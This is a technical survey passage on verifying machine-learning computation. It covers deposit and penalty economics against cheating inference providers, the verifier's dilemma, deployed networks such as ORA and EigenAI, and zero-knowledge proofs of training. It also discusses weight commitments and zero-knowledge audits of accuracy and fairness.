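Honesty therefore pays better when

qP > C − C′.

To deter cheating, the probability of being caught times the penalty must exceed what a cheat saves. If the proper model costs $1.00 per job and a cheaper one costs $0.20, and the network catches cheats by rechecking 1% of jobs, the penalty must be over $80. Rechecking 10% lowers this to $8 but requires more computation.

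False alarms raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. Yao and colleagues show that if an honest provider is wrongly penalized with probability e, the condition for deterrence becomes (q − e)P > C − C′. With q at 1% and e at 0.5%, the penalty required in the example doubles to $160, and honest providers lose an average of $0.80 per job to false accusations. A statistical test that is accurate enough for a one-off audit may therefore be too unreliable for automatic fines.

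The calculation also assumes that the provider cheats only to save computation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system intended partly for bots that trade and manage funds. If a provider could make $10,000 by falsifying one reply to such a bot, a 1% chance of being caught would deter it only if the penalty exceeded $1 million. Yao and colleagues treat targeted cheating as unprofitable because it takes so much computation, but they compare its cost only with the fee for the job and leave out any gains the attacker might make elsewhere.

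A deposit can also become too small to deter cheating after the first penalty. Suppose a provider deposits $400, the network rechecks 1% of jobs, and each failed check costs 20% of the deposit. The expected penalty for cheating on a job is 0.01 × 0.2 × $400 = $0.80, which equals what the provider saves by cheating. After one failed check, the deposit is $320 and the expected penalty is $0.64, so cheating becomes profitable. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, calculate the extra deposit that would make constant cheating unprofitable. In this example, if the provider has a 95% chance of staying for another round, the extra deposit is about 4%, but it grows without limit as that chance approaches 100%.

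Constant cheating would raise a provider's profit by an estimated 5.4% to 8.2% on EigenAI, and by less on two similar systems, VeriLLM and Sertn, although all three satisfy the condition for a single job. These figures come from a model and are not evidence that anyone has cheated. Either taking the whole deposit at the first offence or requiring providers to top it up before they take more work would remove the extra profit.

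Deposits exclude people who own a GPU but have little cash. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes using a worker's earnings as collateral instead. A newcomer has almost no earnings to lose, so by the condition above the network has to recheck more of their jobs.

### The verifier's dilemma

The probability q depends on validators recomputing the results. Zhao and colleagues recognised that validators have no reason to do this if nobody cheats, and that once they stop, cheating becomes profitable again.

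Conway and colleagues analyse this as a game between one provider and one validator. Running the model costs k, and catching a cheat earns the validator r. If a false result stands, the validator loses l and the provider gains b. If the validator catches the cheat, the provider loses its deposit D. Neither side has a best fixed choice. In equilibrium, the provider cheats just often enough that the validator gains nothing by switching between checking and not checking, and the validator checks just often enough to leave the provider equally indifferent:

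- probability of cheating = k/(r + l)
- probability of checking = (b + k)/(b + D).

With k = $1 and r + l = $100, the provider cheats 1% of the time. With b = $9 and D = $91, the validator checks 10% of the time. Raising the deposit to $991 without changing the reward reduces checking to 1% and leaves cheating at 1%. A larger deposit reduces cheating only if some of it goes to the validator who catches the cheat. Making checking cheaper also reduces cheating. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports a check that costs about 1% as much as inference.

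opML borrows another solution from research on rollups, the *attention challenge*. The provider first posts a hash of its address and the result, without revealing the result. Each validator hashes its own address with the result, and must respond if the hash falls below a set threshold. A validator who hasn't run the model doesn't know whether it has to respond. If staying silent when a response is due costs G, and this happens with probability t, then checking is always worthwhile when tG > k.

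In Conway and colleagues' example, k is $0.001, t is 0.1% and G is $1, so tG equals k, but the condition requires it to be greater. The scheme adds $0.002 per request, twice the cost of the computation. Validators could also share one computation among themselves. If the result is a short answer such as "yes" or "no", a lazy validator could find it by hashing each possible answer with the provider's address.

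TAO uses users' fees to pay a randomly chosen committee, even when the committee finds nothing wrong. This covers the cost of checking, but doesn't by itself stop a member from approving a result without rerunning anything. Zhao and colleagues' alternative training seeds address that problem, because a verifier has to do the work to find them.

### What networks have deployed

Some of these designs are in use, while others exist only as tested software.

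| Network or system | How it checks work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ORA's AI oracle | opML disputes | Contracts on Ethereum and Linea |
| EigenAI | Exact re-execution on the same type of GPU, with deposits | Deployed |
| Prime Intellect | TOPLOC fingerprints | Used in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2 |
| Gensyn | Verde and RepOps | Tested in early 2025, with a smart-contract referee left to future work |
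| TAO | Disputes with tolerances | Prototype on an Ethereum test network |

An *oracle* supplies a smart contract with information from outside the blockchain. Blockworks reported the launch of ORA's AI oracle in *ORA’s on-chain AI oracle is now available on Ethereum mainnet*, and Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, lists Llama 3 8B and the image generator Stable Diffusion as available models. *Fortytwo* reports that the oracle has run millions of inferences without a successful attack. This is weak evidence of security unless we know how many of those results anyone recomputed.

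According to ORA's own description, *OAO*, the oracle passes a result to the customer's contract as soon as the provider uploads it, and sends a correction if a challenge later succeeds. A contract that pays out on the first message may be acting on a result nobody has checked, so it should wait for the challenge period to end.

EigenAI, which Shang and colleagues count among the deployed systems, restricts providers to fixed GPU types and driver versions so that a challenger can demand an exact match. Prime Intellect chose TOPLOC, a looser test that can accept text from a different model. Bittensor, one of the best-known of these networks, pays participants in its own tokens. Each of its sub-networks has its own rules for scoring work, so Bittensor offers no single guarantee that a particular computation took place.

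### When a contract needs a SNARK

Refereed disputes work poorly when the contract can't wait, when the data is secret, or when only one company has the model. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, give the example of a hospital that wants to prove an AI diagnosis to an insurer without revealing its model or the patient's data. Re-execution would expose both. Song rejects refereed delegation for closed models because no second, honest party has a copy to run. A SNARK avoids these problems, and the result is final once the contract verifies the proof. But producing the proof may take longer than a challenge period, and then the dispute system reaches a final result sooner.

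The cost of verifying a proof on a blockchain depends mostly on the proof system and hardly at all on the size of the model. Groth16 is a SNARK with proofs of a few hundred bytes, and verifying one takes four *pairings*, an operation on elliptic curves. In 2019 Ethereum set the price at 45,000 gas plus 34,000 per pairing, or 181,000 gas for all four, and each public input adds about 6,000. With the basic transaction fee the total is roughly 200,000 gas, about one 15,000th of the cost of the matrix product that Conway and colleagues cite. If gas costs 5 billionths of an ether and an ether costs $3,000, that is about $3. Larger proofs cost much more. At 16 gas per byte, sending zkCNN's 341-kilobyte proof to a contract would cost over 5 million gas before any verification. Developers can use frameworks such as ezkl for on-chain proofs.

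A contract pays this fee for every result, and the provider must prove each one, whereas a dispute system incurs its main costs only when somebody objects. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation spent on proving by requiring proofs for only a small random sample of requests, as Kang and colleagues had suggested for image classifiers.

Conway and colleagues suggest that the parties bisect the computation only until the disputed part is short enough to prove with a SNARK. If a SNARK can cover 1,000 instructions, a dispute over a million instructions takes about ten rounds instead of 20. Comparing nine intermediate states per round instead of one reduces this to three rounds.

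## Zero-knowledge proofs of training, 2023 to 2026

Settling a dispute by re-execution requires a second party that holds the data. A zero-knowledge proof of training doesn't. The developer publishes commitments to a dataset and to the finished weights, and proves that a named algorithm, run on that data from a fixed start, produced those weights. She claims to know a dataset D and a sequence of weights θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T such that

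θ_{t+1} = Step(θ_t, B_t) for every t from 0 to T − 1,

where an agreed rule draws each batch B_t from D, and the commitments match D, θ₀ and θ_T. The verifier knows the algorithm and its settings but not the data or the weights. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the first formal definition under that name.

### What training adds to inference

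If a layer computes Y = XW, the backward pass receives the gradient G of the loss with respect to Y and computes two more products. XᵀG is the gradient for the weights, and GWᵀ is the gradient passed to the previous layer. A training step therefore has about three matrix products for each one in inference. The widely used optimizer Adam adds a square root and a division for every weight at every step, and keeps running averages that the prover must also commit to. The weights are represented as integers, and the unit they count must be small enough to record the updates. If weights are stored in units of 1/16, an update of 0.01 rounds to zero and leaves the weight unchanged.

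Each training step also starts from the weights that the previous step produced. In the single-weight model from the first section, training moves the weight from 1 to 1.8 and then to 2.28. Proving that one valid step starts at 1 and another ends at 2.28 doesn't show that training went from 1 to 2.28 unless the first step ends where the second begins. The prover therefore commits to 1.8 once, and both proofs refer to that commitment. A proof of a real training run has to link many thousands of steps this way.

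### Logistic regression

Garg and colleagues started with logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. They combined SNARK techniques with MPC-in-the-head, a method in which the prover simulates several parties who each hold a random-looking share of the secret data and compute the result together. The prover commits to a record of what each party would see. The verifier then picks a few records for her to open and checks that they are consistent with each other. The opened records are too few to reveal the data.

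*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg and colleagues, 2023) reports a proof of training on a 4-gigabyte dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. For the whole training run, the prover needed about an hour of preparation with the data and just under ten minutes for the part that depends on the model. The verifier checked the model-dependent part in under half a minute. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the proof is 350 megabytes, which is small compared with the dataset but thousands of times larger than a typical SNARK. The protocol processes the data as a stream, so the prover's memory doesn't have to grow with the size of the computation. However, the model has only about a thousand weights and no hidden layers.

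### zkDL: stacking layers and steps

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, moved to neural networks with ReLU. For each ReLU, let z be the input, a the output, g_a the gradient that arrives during the backward pass, and g_z the gradient that leaves it. The prover supplies the absolute value m of z and a bit s, which is 1 if z is positive, and these satisfy

z = m(2s − 1), a = ms, g_z = g_a·s.

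For z = 22 and an incoming gradient of 5, the prover supplies m = 22 and s = 1, so 22 passes forward and 5 passes back. For z = −38 she supplies m = 38 and s = 0, and nothing passes in either direction. The verifier uses a random challenge to merge the three equations into one. The proof must also show that s is a bit and that m isn't negative. Otherwise she could supply m = −22 and s = 0 for z = 22, which satisfies the equations but gives an output of 0.

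Committing to these values at every layer and step takes work, but the proof then doesn't have to follow the order of the computation. The prover can stack all the matrix products of the same shape, across layers and steps, and prove them together with one sumcheck. Stacking 1,024 products adds about ten rounds to the sumcheck and avoids 1,024 separate proofs. The commitments grow with the square root of the amount of data in them, so 100 times as many steps make them about ten times as large.

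On a GPU, zkDL took less than a second to prove each training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images. At that speed, proving 200 passes through the 50,000 training images would take up to 43 hours. That is practical for a network of this size, but the proof grows with the length of the run.

### Kaizen: proofs that check earlier proofs

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that removes that growth. Kaizen proves each gradient step with a GKR-style protocol and then joins the steps by recursion.

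Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can write it as a circuit and prove that she did it. Suppose she already has a proof that a valid step leads from 1 to 1.8. Her next proof makes two claims:

- a valid step leads from 1.8 to 2.28
- she holds a proof for 1.8 that the verifier's program accepts.

The verifier checks only the second proof. If it is sound, a valid first proof must exist, which shows that the earlier step was done correctly. After a million steps, the prover still sends a single proof of the same size, and she doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train.

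Each step now takes more work because the prover must also prove a verification. Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed a more efficient way to do this for GKR-style proofs, partly by merging checks of committed polynomials. They report that it is 24 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs and uses 27 times less memory. For VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, and a batch of 16, the prover takes 15 minutes per step. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset.

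One pass through 50,000 images at that batch size takes 3,125 steps, and proving them would take about a month. Two hundred passes would take nearly 18 years to prove. The comparison with zkDL isn't quite fair, because zkDL doesn't provide a constant-size proof and because the number of weights is a poor guide to the amount of arithmetic. A convolutional network like VGG-11 uses each weight at many positions in an image. Abbaszadeh and colleagues also tested tree-shaped recursion, in which the prover merges proofs of neighbouring stretches of training. Training has to run in order, but once the prover has the intermediate weights, several machines can prove different stretches at once.

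### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning needs fewer steps than training from scratch, and the developer can leave most of the weights unchanged. LoRA, a common method, freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, the developer trains 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The proof can then omit the weight gradients of the frozen matrices, but it must still cover backpropagation through them.

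*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes VeriLoRA, by Guofu Liao and colleagues, as the first system to prove such steps. Each proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for a single batch, and takes about 250 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take almost three days, which a company could accept for an important model, but this doesn't include the time needed to join the steps into a single proof.

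### What zkLLMPoT proves

zkLLMPoT stands for "zero knowledge proof of training for large language models", but it doesn't prove training. Liang and colleagues prove only that

v = L(f_θ(S)),

where θ is the committed model, S is text that an auditor chose, and v is the model's loss or another score on that text. The statement contains no training data, gradients or optimizer. A developer who had stolen the weights, or trained them on data she had promised not to use, could produce the same valid proof. In the terms used by Peng and colleagues, this is a proof of testing.

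Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, and the proof is still useful. The auditor sets the target score and the developer commits to her weights before he reveals the text, so she can't adjust the model to the test. She may still have trained on the text if it comes from a public benchmark, so the auditor needs fresh material. The protocol can also show that a fine-tuned model does better than an earlier committed version. Liang and colleagues suggest treating a low loss on one passage as a sign that the model memorized it, but that has the same weakness as ordinary membership inference.

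Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on 512 tokens of text. Verification takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are about 17 to 20 megabytes. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, once per model. They got these figures by timing the main operations separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and adding up the results, not by running complete proofs. A loss averaged over 512 tokens is also noisy, and testing 100 passages of that length to reduce the noise would take 68 to 98 minutes on the smaller models.

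| System | Model | What the time covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | The whole run | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
| zkDL | Eight layers, 10 million weights | One step, batch of 64 | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights | One step, batch of 16 | 15 minutes |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | One step | 5.5 minutes |
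| VeriLoRA | 13 billion weights, mostly frozen | One fine-tuning step | About 250 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | One test on 512 tokens | 41 to 59 seconds (sum of parts) |

Liang and colleagues compare their figures with those of Kaizen and ZkAudit and correctly conclude that zkLLMPoT certifies a much larger model in less time than the others take for one step. It can do this because the statement it proves is much easier to prove.

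### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the real thing for the largest models. They object that earlier systems prove a fixed-point version of training, whereas governments would want to know which computation the chips performed. Their design works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the training step.
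2. She trains with deterministic software. At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of values per layer, and the hashes go into a chain.
3. A device on the cables between machines hashes the traffic, so that she can't invent records of training that never took place.
4. When the run ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain. Only then does he reveal a random seed that he committed to beforehand, which selects steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
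5. She repeats the selected computations and proves that the chosen numbers follow from the committed ones under the GPU's own rounding rules.

The proofs use a zkVM, a general-purpose system for proving that a program ran correctly, with special circuits for floating-point operations. Freivalds' check would take far less work, but it would reject correct results because Cx and A(Bx) round differently in floating point, even when the GPU computed C correctly.

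Only the parts of this design that run during training exist in any form.

| Part | What exists |
|---|---|
| Deterministic training | Measured: 1.6% to 8.2% slower for a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs |
| Hashing during training | A test version added 1.6% to 3.3%, and the target of 0.5% to 1.5% is an estimate |
| Hashing network traffic | Needs a new device and a fixed way to match traffic to the model's values |
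| Floating-point circuits | A design, with an estimated 90 constraints per multiplication and addition |
| Proof of a backward pass in floating point | Nobody has demonstrated one for a whole language model |

The promised "single-digit" percentage overhead is an extrapolation. The measured figures alone add up to as much as 11.5%, and the slowdown from determinism grows with the length of the text. The figures also exclude tensor parallelism, a standard way to split each layer among GPUs. For tensor parallelism, the deterministic settings of Nvidia's communication library reduced bandwidth by at least 64%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype in about three years and list 13 open problems. They call the missing proof of the backward pass the riskiest, because failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models,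 reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres.

### How much a sampled proof can miss

The overhead is low mainly because most of the training run is never proved. The team estimates that proving every step of training a 405-billion-parameter model would cost about 14 times as much as the training itself.

As with Song's random picks, widespread cheating is much easier to catch than rare cheating. If 1% of the steps are false, the chance that 1,000 random checks miss them all is 0.004%. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the same number of checks has a 1% chance of finding it. The same problem arises within a step, where the prover opens 4,605 random entries of each selected matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance rises to 1%, and a single wrong entry among 33 million would nearly always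 go undetected.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the protocol is "detection-grade, not universal". In the main text, they make the stronger claim that a developer can't exceed a declared limit on computation without breaking the proof system. A running total enforces such a limit only if every step has a proof, and in this protocol only the sampled steps do.

The design should be much better at catching large violations of a compute limit. A developer who secretly trained on ten times the declared data would fail nine out of ten input checks, so two checks would catch her with 99% probability. If she trained on only 10% more data than declared, reaching the same probability would take 49 checks. The network device would reveal extra training steps because it counts exchanges between machines, but it can't detect training on machines it isn't connected to or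 traffic between GPUs in the same machine. The design therefore seems well suited to checking the approximate scale of a declared run, but poorly suited to finding a backdoor planted through a single batch.

### What the trainer can still choose

A developer who proves every training step can still influence the result through the random seed, which typically sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that a prover who picks the seed can bias the model while running the algorithm correctly. For example, a lender could train a credit model once with each of 1,000 seeds, keep the version that treats some group worst, and produce a valid proof of that run.

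Choi and colleagues found that a language model fits recent examples slightly better than older ones, so a developer who controls the order of the training data can put the examples she wants to emphasize at the end. They proposed deriving the order from a hash of the dataset, which prevents her from choosing it directly. But she can still try different orders by changing the 32-bit number that also goes into the hash, or by adding a meaningless example to the dataset.

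A better rule is for the verifier to supply the seed after the developer has committed to the data and settings. The developer could still abandon a run she didn't like and start again with a new commitment, and a proof of one run doesn't reveal how many others there were. If test scores vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 runs will score about 2.5 points above the average. Requiring developers to register each run before it starts would reveal the other runs, provided that they couldn't train in secret first.

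Randomness is an even bigger problem when it is part of the developer's promise. Differentially private training adds noise to the gradients to hide the influence of any one person's data. A developer who chose the noise herself could cancel its effect, so the proof must cover how she generated the noise. Liang and colleagues cite Confidential-DPproof, a system that does this, which took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights and needed the verifier online throughout.

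Tan and colleagues avoid the problem for models that have a mathematically best set of weights, such as many forms of regression. They prove that the finished model is close to that optimum, however the developer found it. In the single-weight example, the loss (2θ − 6)² is lowest at θ = 3 and its gradient is 8(θ − 3), so a gradient of 0.08 shows that the weight is within 0.01 of the best value, without any record of the training steps. The statement they prove doesn't grow with the number of steps, and the seed hardly matters because every honest run ends near the same point. Deep networks have no single optimum, so a developer who proves how she trained one can still choose among many different outcomes.

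## Weight commitments and zero-knowledge audits, 2020 to 2026

An auditor can test a finished model without controlling how it was trained. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, point out that ordinary audits rely on the developer's own documents, which lets the developer report selectively. Outsiders often can't repeat the tests because they can't get the model or the data. In a zero-knowledge audit, the developer proves a test result while keeping the model's weights secret. The result helps a customer only if the developer uses the same weights to answer that customer's queries later.

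### Linking the audit to the reply

The link takes three steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment C to her weights.
2. She proves that the weights in C have some property, such as 90% accuracy on a given test.
3. With every reply, she proves that the weights in C produced it from the customer's prompt.

She can't open C to two different sets of weights, so the model that passed the test also produced the reply. Without step 3, she could pass the audit with one model and serve a cheaper one. Without step 2, the customer would know only that the same unknown model wrote all the replies. If she could choose C after seeing the test, she could train the model on the answers before committing to it. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) stress in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof of inference ties a reply to the committed weights, not to any reference model or amount of computation.

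Customers also need to know that they all hold the same commitment C. Otherwise, a provider could give them different commitments, have only one audited, and serve other models under the rest. Solberg therefore has a registry publish the commitment when the developer releases the model.

The audit must also cover the exact version of the model that the proofs describe. Solberg's integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 1.4 points below the 16-bit original on MMLU, a multi-subject exam. On 1,319 school maths problems, it began 527 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. An evaluator who tested the original but relied on proofs about the integer version would have tested a model that behaves noticeably differently from the one the proofs cover.

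### Plain roots and hiding commitments

Anyone can recompute Solberg's unsalted root from an open model's weights, so nobody has to trust the registry. The same root can be used for any number of proofs.

The developer of a closed model could let an auditor recompute the hiding commitment from the weights and salts and sign it. Without that access, the auditor knows only what the developer has proved about the weights. A hiding commitment also protects a provider that relabels someone else's open model as its own. If the provider published an unsalted root instead, a suspicious customer could hash the open weights the same way and detect an unaltered copy by comparing the results.

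Information about a model's weights can leak even when the commitment to them is hiding. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to generate a proof could reveal such information, a risk that this version doesn't address.

### How openings wear out a commitment

Repeated use can also leak the weights. Systems such as Sable treat a column of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and put the polynomial's values, rather than the weights themselves, into the Merkle tree. They commit to values at twice as many points as there are coefficients. Changing one weight then alters at least half of the values, so a few random openings will probably reveal the change.

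Two weights, 5 and 3, can be encoded modulo 101 as the polynomial 5 + 3X, whose values at X = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 11, 14 and 17. If one proof opens the first value and a later proof opens the third, a customer who has both can calculate the weights. The slope is (14 − 8)/2 = 3, and the constant term is 8 − 3 = 5.

Sable's largest columns have 2²³ weights and 2²⁴ values, stored in 2²² groups of four. Each proof opens 153 random groups, so after T proofs the expected share of the groups that customers have seen is

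1 − e^(−153T/2²²).

Half of the values are enough to recover the column, and the share reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs (T = 2²² × ln 2 / 153). Customers could pool their proofs to reach that number. Solberg reports 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B, and at that rate a thousand GPUs would produce 19,000 proofs in about half an hour.

A developer can add random coefficients to keep openings from revealing information about the weights. With weights 5 and 3 and a random coefficient of 40, the polynomial is 5 + 3X + 40X². Its value at X = 1 is 48, but any other pair of weights could give 48 with a suitable random coefficient. A second opening would start to reveal information about the weights, so the developer needs another random coefficient for each further opening. Song notes that fresh random masks in each proof don't help, because the verifier still has to read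 the same stored values.

A hiding commitment of this kind can therefore be used only a limited number of times. FlashProve's covers at most 688,127 batches, according to Solberg. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which is consistent with Infobae's figure of roughly 16 million. The provider must then make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes, according to Help Net Security. With 1,024-token requests, one GPU proving 110 tokens per second would take nearly five years to reach the limit, and a thousand GPUs would take less than two days.

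Computing a new commitment takes negligible work at that scale, but the audit refers to the old one, so the developer has to show that both contain the same weights. She could use the random-point comparison from sumcheck. After she has fixed both commitments, the verifier picks a random point, and she proves in zero knowledge that the extensions of both sets of weights have the same value there. This comparison also opens the old commitment, so she must do it before she reaches the limit. Alternatively, an auditor with access to the weights could certify each new commitment.

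Song claims to have removed the limit by keeping the opened values secret. His prover opens random columns inside the proof and shows that they match the commitment and pass the check, while the verifier learns only their positions. The design needs up to 64 bytes of storage per weight, or about 26 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights. The claim needs outside review. Song is an independent researcher, and he lists part of the zero-knowledge proof for his newer, faster prover as unfinished.

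### What the commitment has to include

A binding commitment can still contain weights outside the valid range. Sable's security argument assumes that every weight lies between −127 and 127, which keeps sums from wrapping around modulo p. If a developer committed to a weight of 1,065,353,217, which is a valid field element, the proof system would treat twice that weight as 1, because the product equals p + 1. Anyone can rule out such values in an open-weight model by recomputing the root from the published weights. For closed weights, Solberg proposes one range proof per release.

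Song's setup proof covers more. The developer proves once that every stored weight is valid in the declared number format and that she correctly converted it to the integers used in later proofs. She must also use the largest scale allowed for each row, because a smaller one would quantize the model unnoticed by rounding away much of the weights' precision. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, generating this proof took an hour on a consumer GPU, and verifying it took a minute. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a 400-billion-weight model would take about four weeks on the same GPU.

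Lookup tables and scaling constants are also part of the model. A developer who could replace the table for the exponential function could change the model's replies without changing any weights. Solberg has the registry publish a digest of these tables and constants alongside the weight commitment, and warns that the server must never supply either the digest or the commitment.

A hidden system prompt can also change a model's behaviour. Sable's verifier requires the whole prompt, including any text the provider adds, and rejects a proof that covers a hidden prefix. Song commits to hidden prompts and templates separately from the weights, and the prover opens them privately in every proof. Changing a prompt does not change the weight commitment, although his current software reruns the setup proof each time.

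Adapters, such as LoRA's pairs of thin matrices, add a correction to the weights. Suppose the developer of the single-weight model from the first section commits to θ = 1.8 but can add an uncommitted correction δ. For the input 2, the output is 2(1.8 + δ), which she can set to any number by choosing δ, so the commitment no longer restricts the output. She has to commit to the adapter too, or merge it into the weights before committing. The auditor has to test the combination of weights and adapter that customers will use.

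A server that uses the committed weights correctly can still influence the result by picking its own random numbers. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4, the server can approve one applicant and refuse an identical one. Sable derives the randomness from a hash of the client's random number, the commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings. The server could still decline to answer until a client's number gives the result the operator wants, so Solberg suggests that clients count how often the server declines.

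### Proofs of accuracy

*Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2020) presents an early zero-knowledge audit. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests to an input, such as whether an applicant earns more than $30,000. The owner commits to the tree, proves that a path through it fits each input, and then proves how many predictions match the correct answers. The proof took 250 seconds for a tree with 1,029 nodes, evaluated on 5,000 public test cases.

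In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used ezkl to extend the idea to neural networks. The developer proves the model's output on each item of a public dataset and publishes the resulting score with a hash of the weights. A customer can later ask for a proof of inference with the same hash.

This method requires one proof of inference per test case, which used to rule out large language models. A FlashProve proof checks a single token by default, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. At FlashProve's reported speed, proving the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU, and the auditor would download nearly 19 gigabytes of proofs. According to Infobae, Anthropic has suggested a related use, proving that a security analysis used a particular model.

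Peng and colleagues include a specified evaluation procedure in their definition of a proof of testing, which matters a great deal for language models. Solberg found that with a short limit on answer length, a score on the school maths problems would mostly measure how often a model wrote out its steps. A developer who could set the limit after seeing the results could pick whichever value favoured her model, and her proof would still be valid.

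Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues presented ZkAudit in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). The developer first proves that the committed weights were trained on the committed data. An auditor can then request the result of any function of the data or weights, for example to check whether the data includes a copyrighted work or whether a recommender suppresses certain posts. The developer returns the result with a proof that it was computed correctly.

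A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the answer to the auditor's question, but answers can reveal secrets. An auditor who asks how many patients in the data have a disease, and then asks again with one patient left out, learns whether that patient has it. Somebody therefore has to decide which questions the developer must answer.

### A fairness proof, step by step

Suppose a lender wants to prove that its model approves two groups of applicants at similar rates, a standard known as demographic parity. A direct protocol works as follows:

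1. The auditor publishes a hash of a test set of 1,000 applicants, with 600 from group A and 400 from group B.
2. The lender publishes its commitment C, and the auditor then reveals the test set.
3. For each applicant, the lender commits to the model's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and proves that the weights in C produce it.
4. It adds up the committed decisions for each group to get the totals a and b, which stay secret.
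5. It proves that the approval rates a/600 and b/400 differ by at most ten percentage points.

The last condition involves fractions, so the lender multiplies both sides by 600 × 400. With D = 400a − 600b, the condition becomes

−24,000 ≤ D ≤ 24,000.

If the model approves 300 people from group A and 180 from group B, the rates are 50% and 45%, and D is 12,000. The lender proves with range checks that 24,000 − D and 24,000 + D both lie between 0 and 65,535. These values are 12,000 and 36,000, so the proof succeeds. If the model had approved only 140 people from group B, D would be 36,000 and 24,000 − D would be −12,000. In the field, −12,000 is represented as p − 12,000, which fails the range check if p is large.

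The auditor learns only that the gap is at most ten points, not the approval rates, any individual decision or the weights. Nearly all of the computation is in the 1,000 proofs of inference, which would take about a day at 88 seconds each, the time Liu and colleagues reported for VGG-16.

Equal approval rates are only one definition of fairness. To compare the rates among applicants who would have repaid, the auditor includes the true outcomes in the test set, and the lender leaves out everyone who defaulted. The rest of the protocol stays the same.

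### Fairness without a test set

Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues (2023) avoid a separate test set in *Confidential-PROFITT*, which covers decision trees. They limit how much each question in the tree can reveal about a protected attribute, measured by information gain on the training data. For example, if a question reaches 50 men and 50 women and 25 of each answer yes, the gain is zero because the answer reveals nothing about sex. If 45 men and five women answer yes, the gain is about 0.53 bits. The company proves that the gain from every question is below a limit, and the proof took less than two minutes on four standard datasets. But the company chooses the training data, and could supply data in which income is unrelated to sex even if the two are related among its customers.

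*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a certificate that the model would treat sufficiently similar people alike, whatever their protected attributes. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a limit on the gap between groups from the weights and summary statistics about the population. This avoids a proof of inference for every applicant, so they could audit a network with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. But the limit can be much larger than the real gap, so a fair model may fail the audit.

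| Audit | Model | What the developer proves | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Fang and colleagues | Decision tree, 1,029 nodes | Accuracy on 5,000 public cases | 250 s |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | Training, then answers about the data or weights | 5.5 minutes per training step |
| Confidential-PROFITT | Decision trees | A limit on what each question reveals | Under 2 minutes |
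| FairZK | Network with 47 million weights | A limit on the gap between groups | 343 s |

### Test data and live use

A developer who chooses the test set can pick easy cases. An auditor can prevent this by supplying the data and keeping it hidden until the developer has committed to her weights, as in the lending example. If the auditor publishes a hash of the data before she commits, he can't later switch to questions that her model is likely to fail.

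If a model gets 90% of 5,000 fresh, randomly chosen test cases right, its accuracy on the population they came from is within about 0.8 percentage points of 90%, with 95% confidence. But the auditor needs new cases for each attempt, or at least a public count of the attempts, because a developer who can submit many models can keep the one that scored best by luck, just as she can with training seeds.

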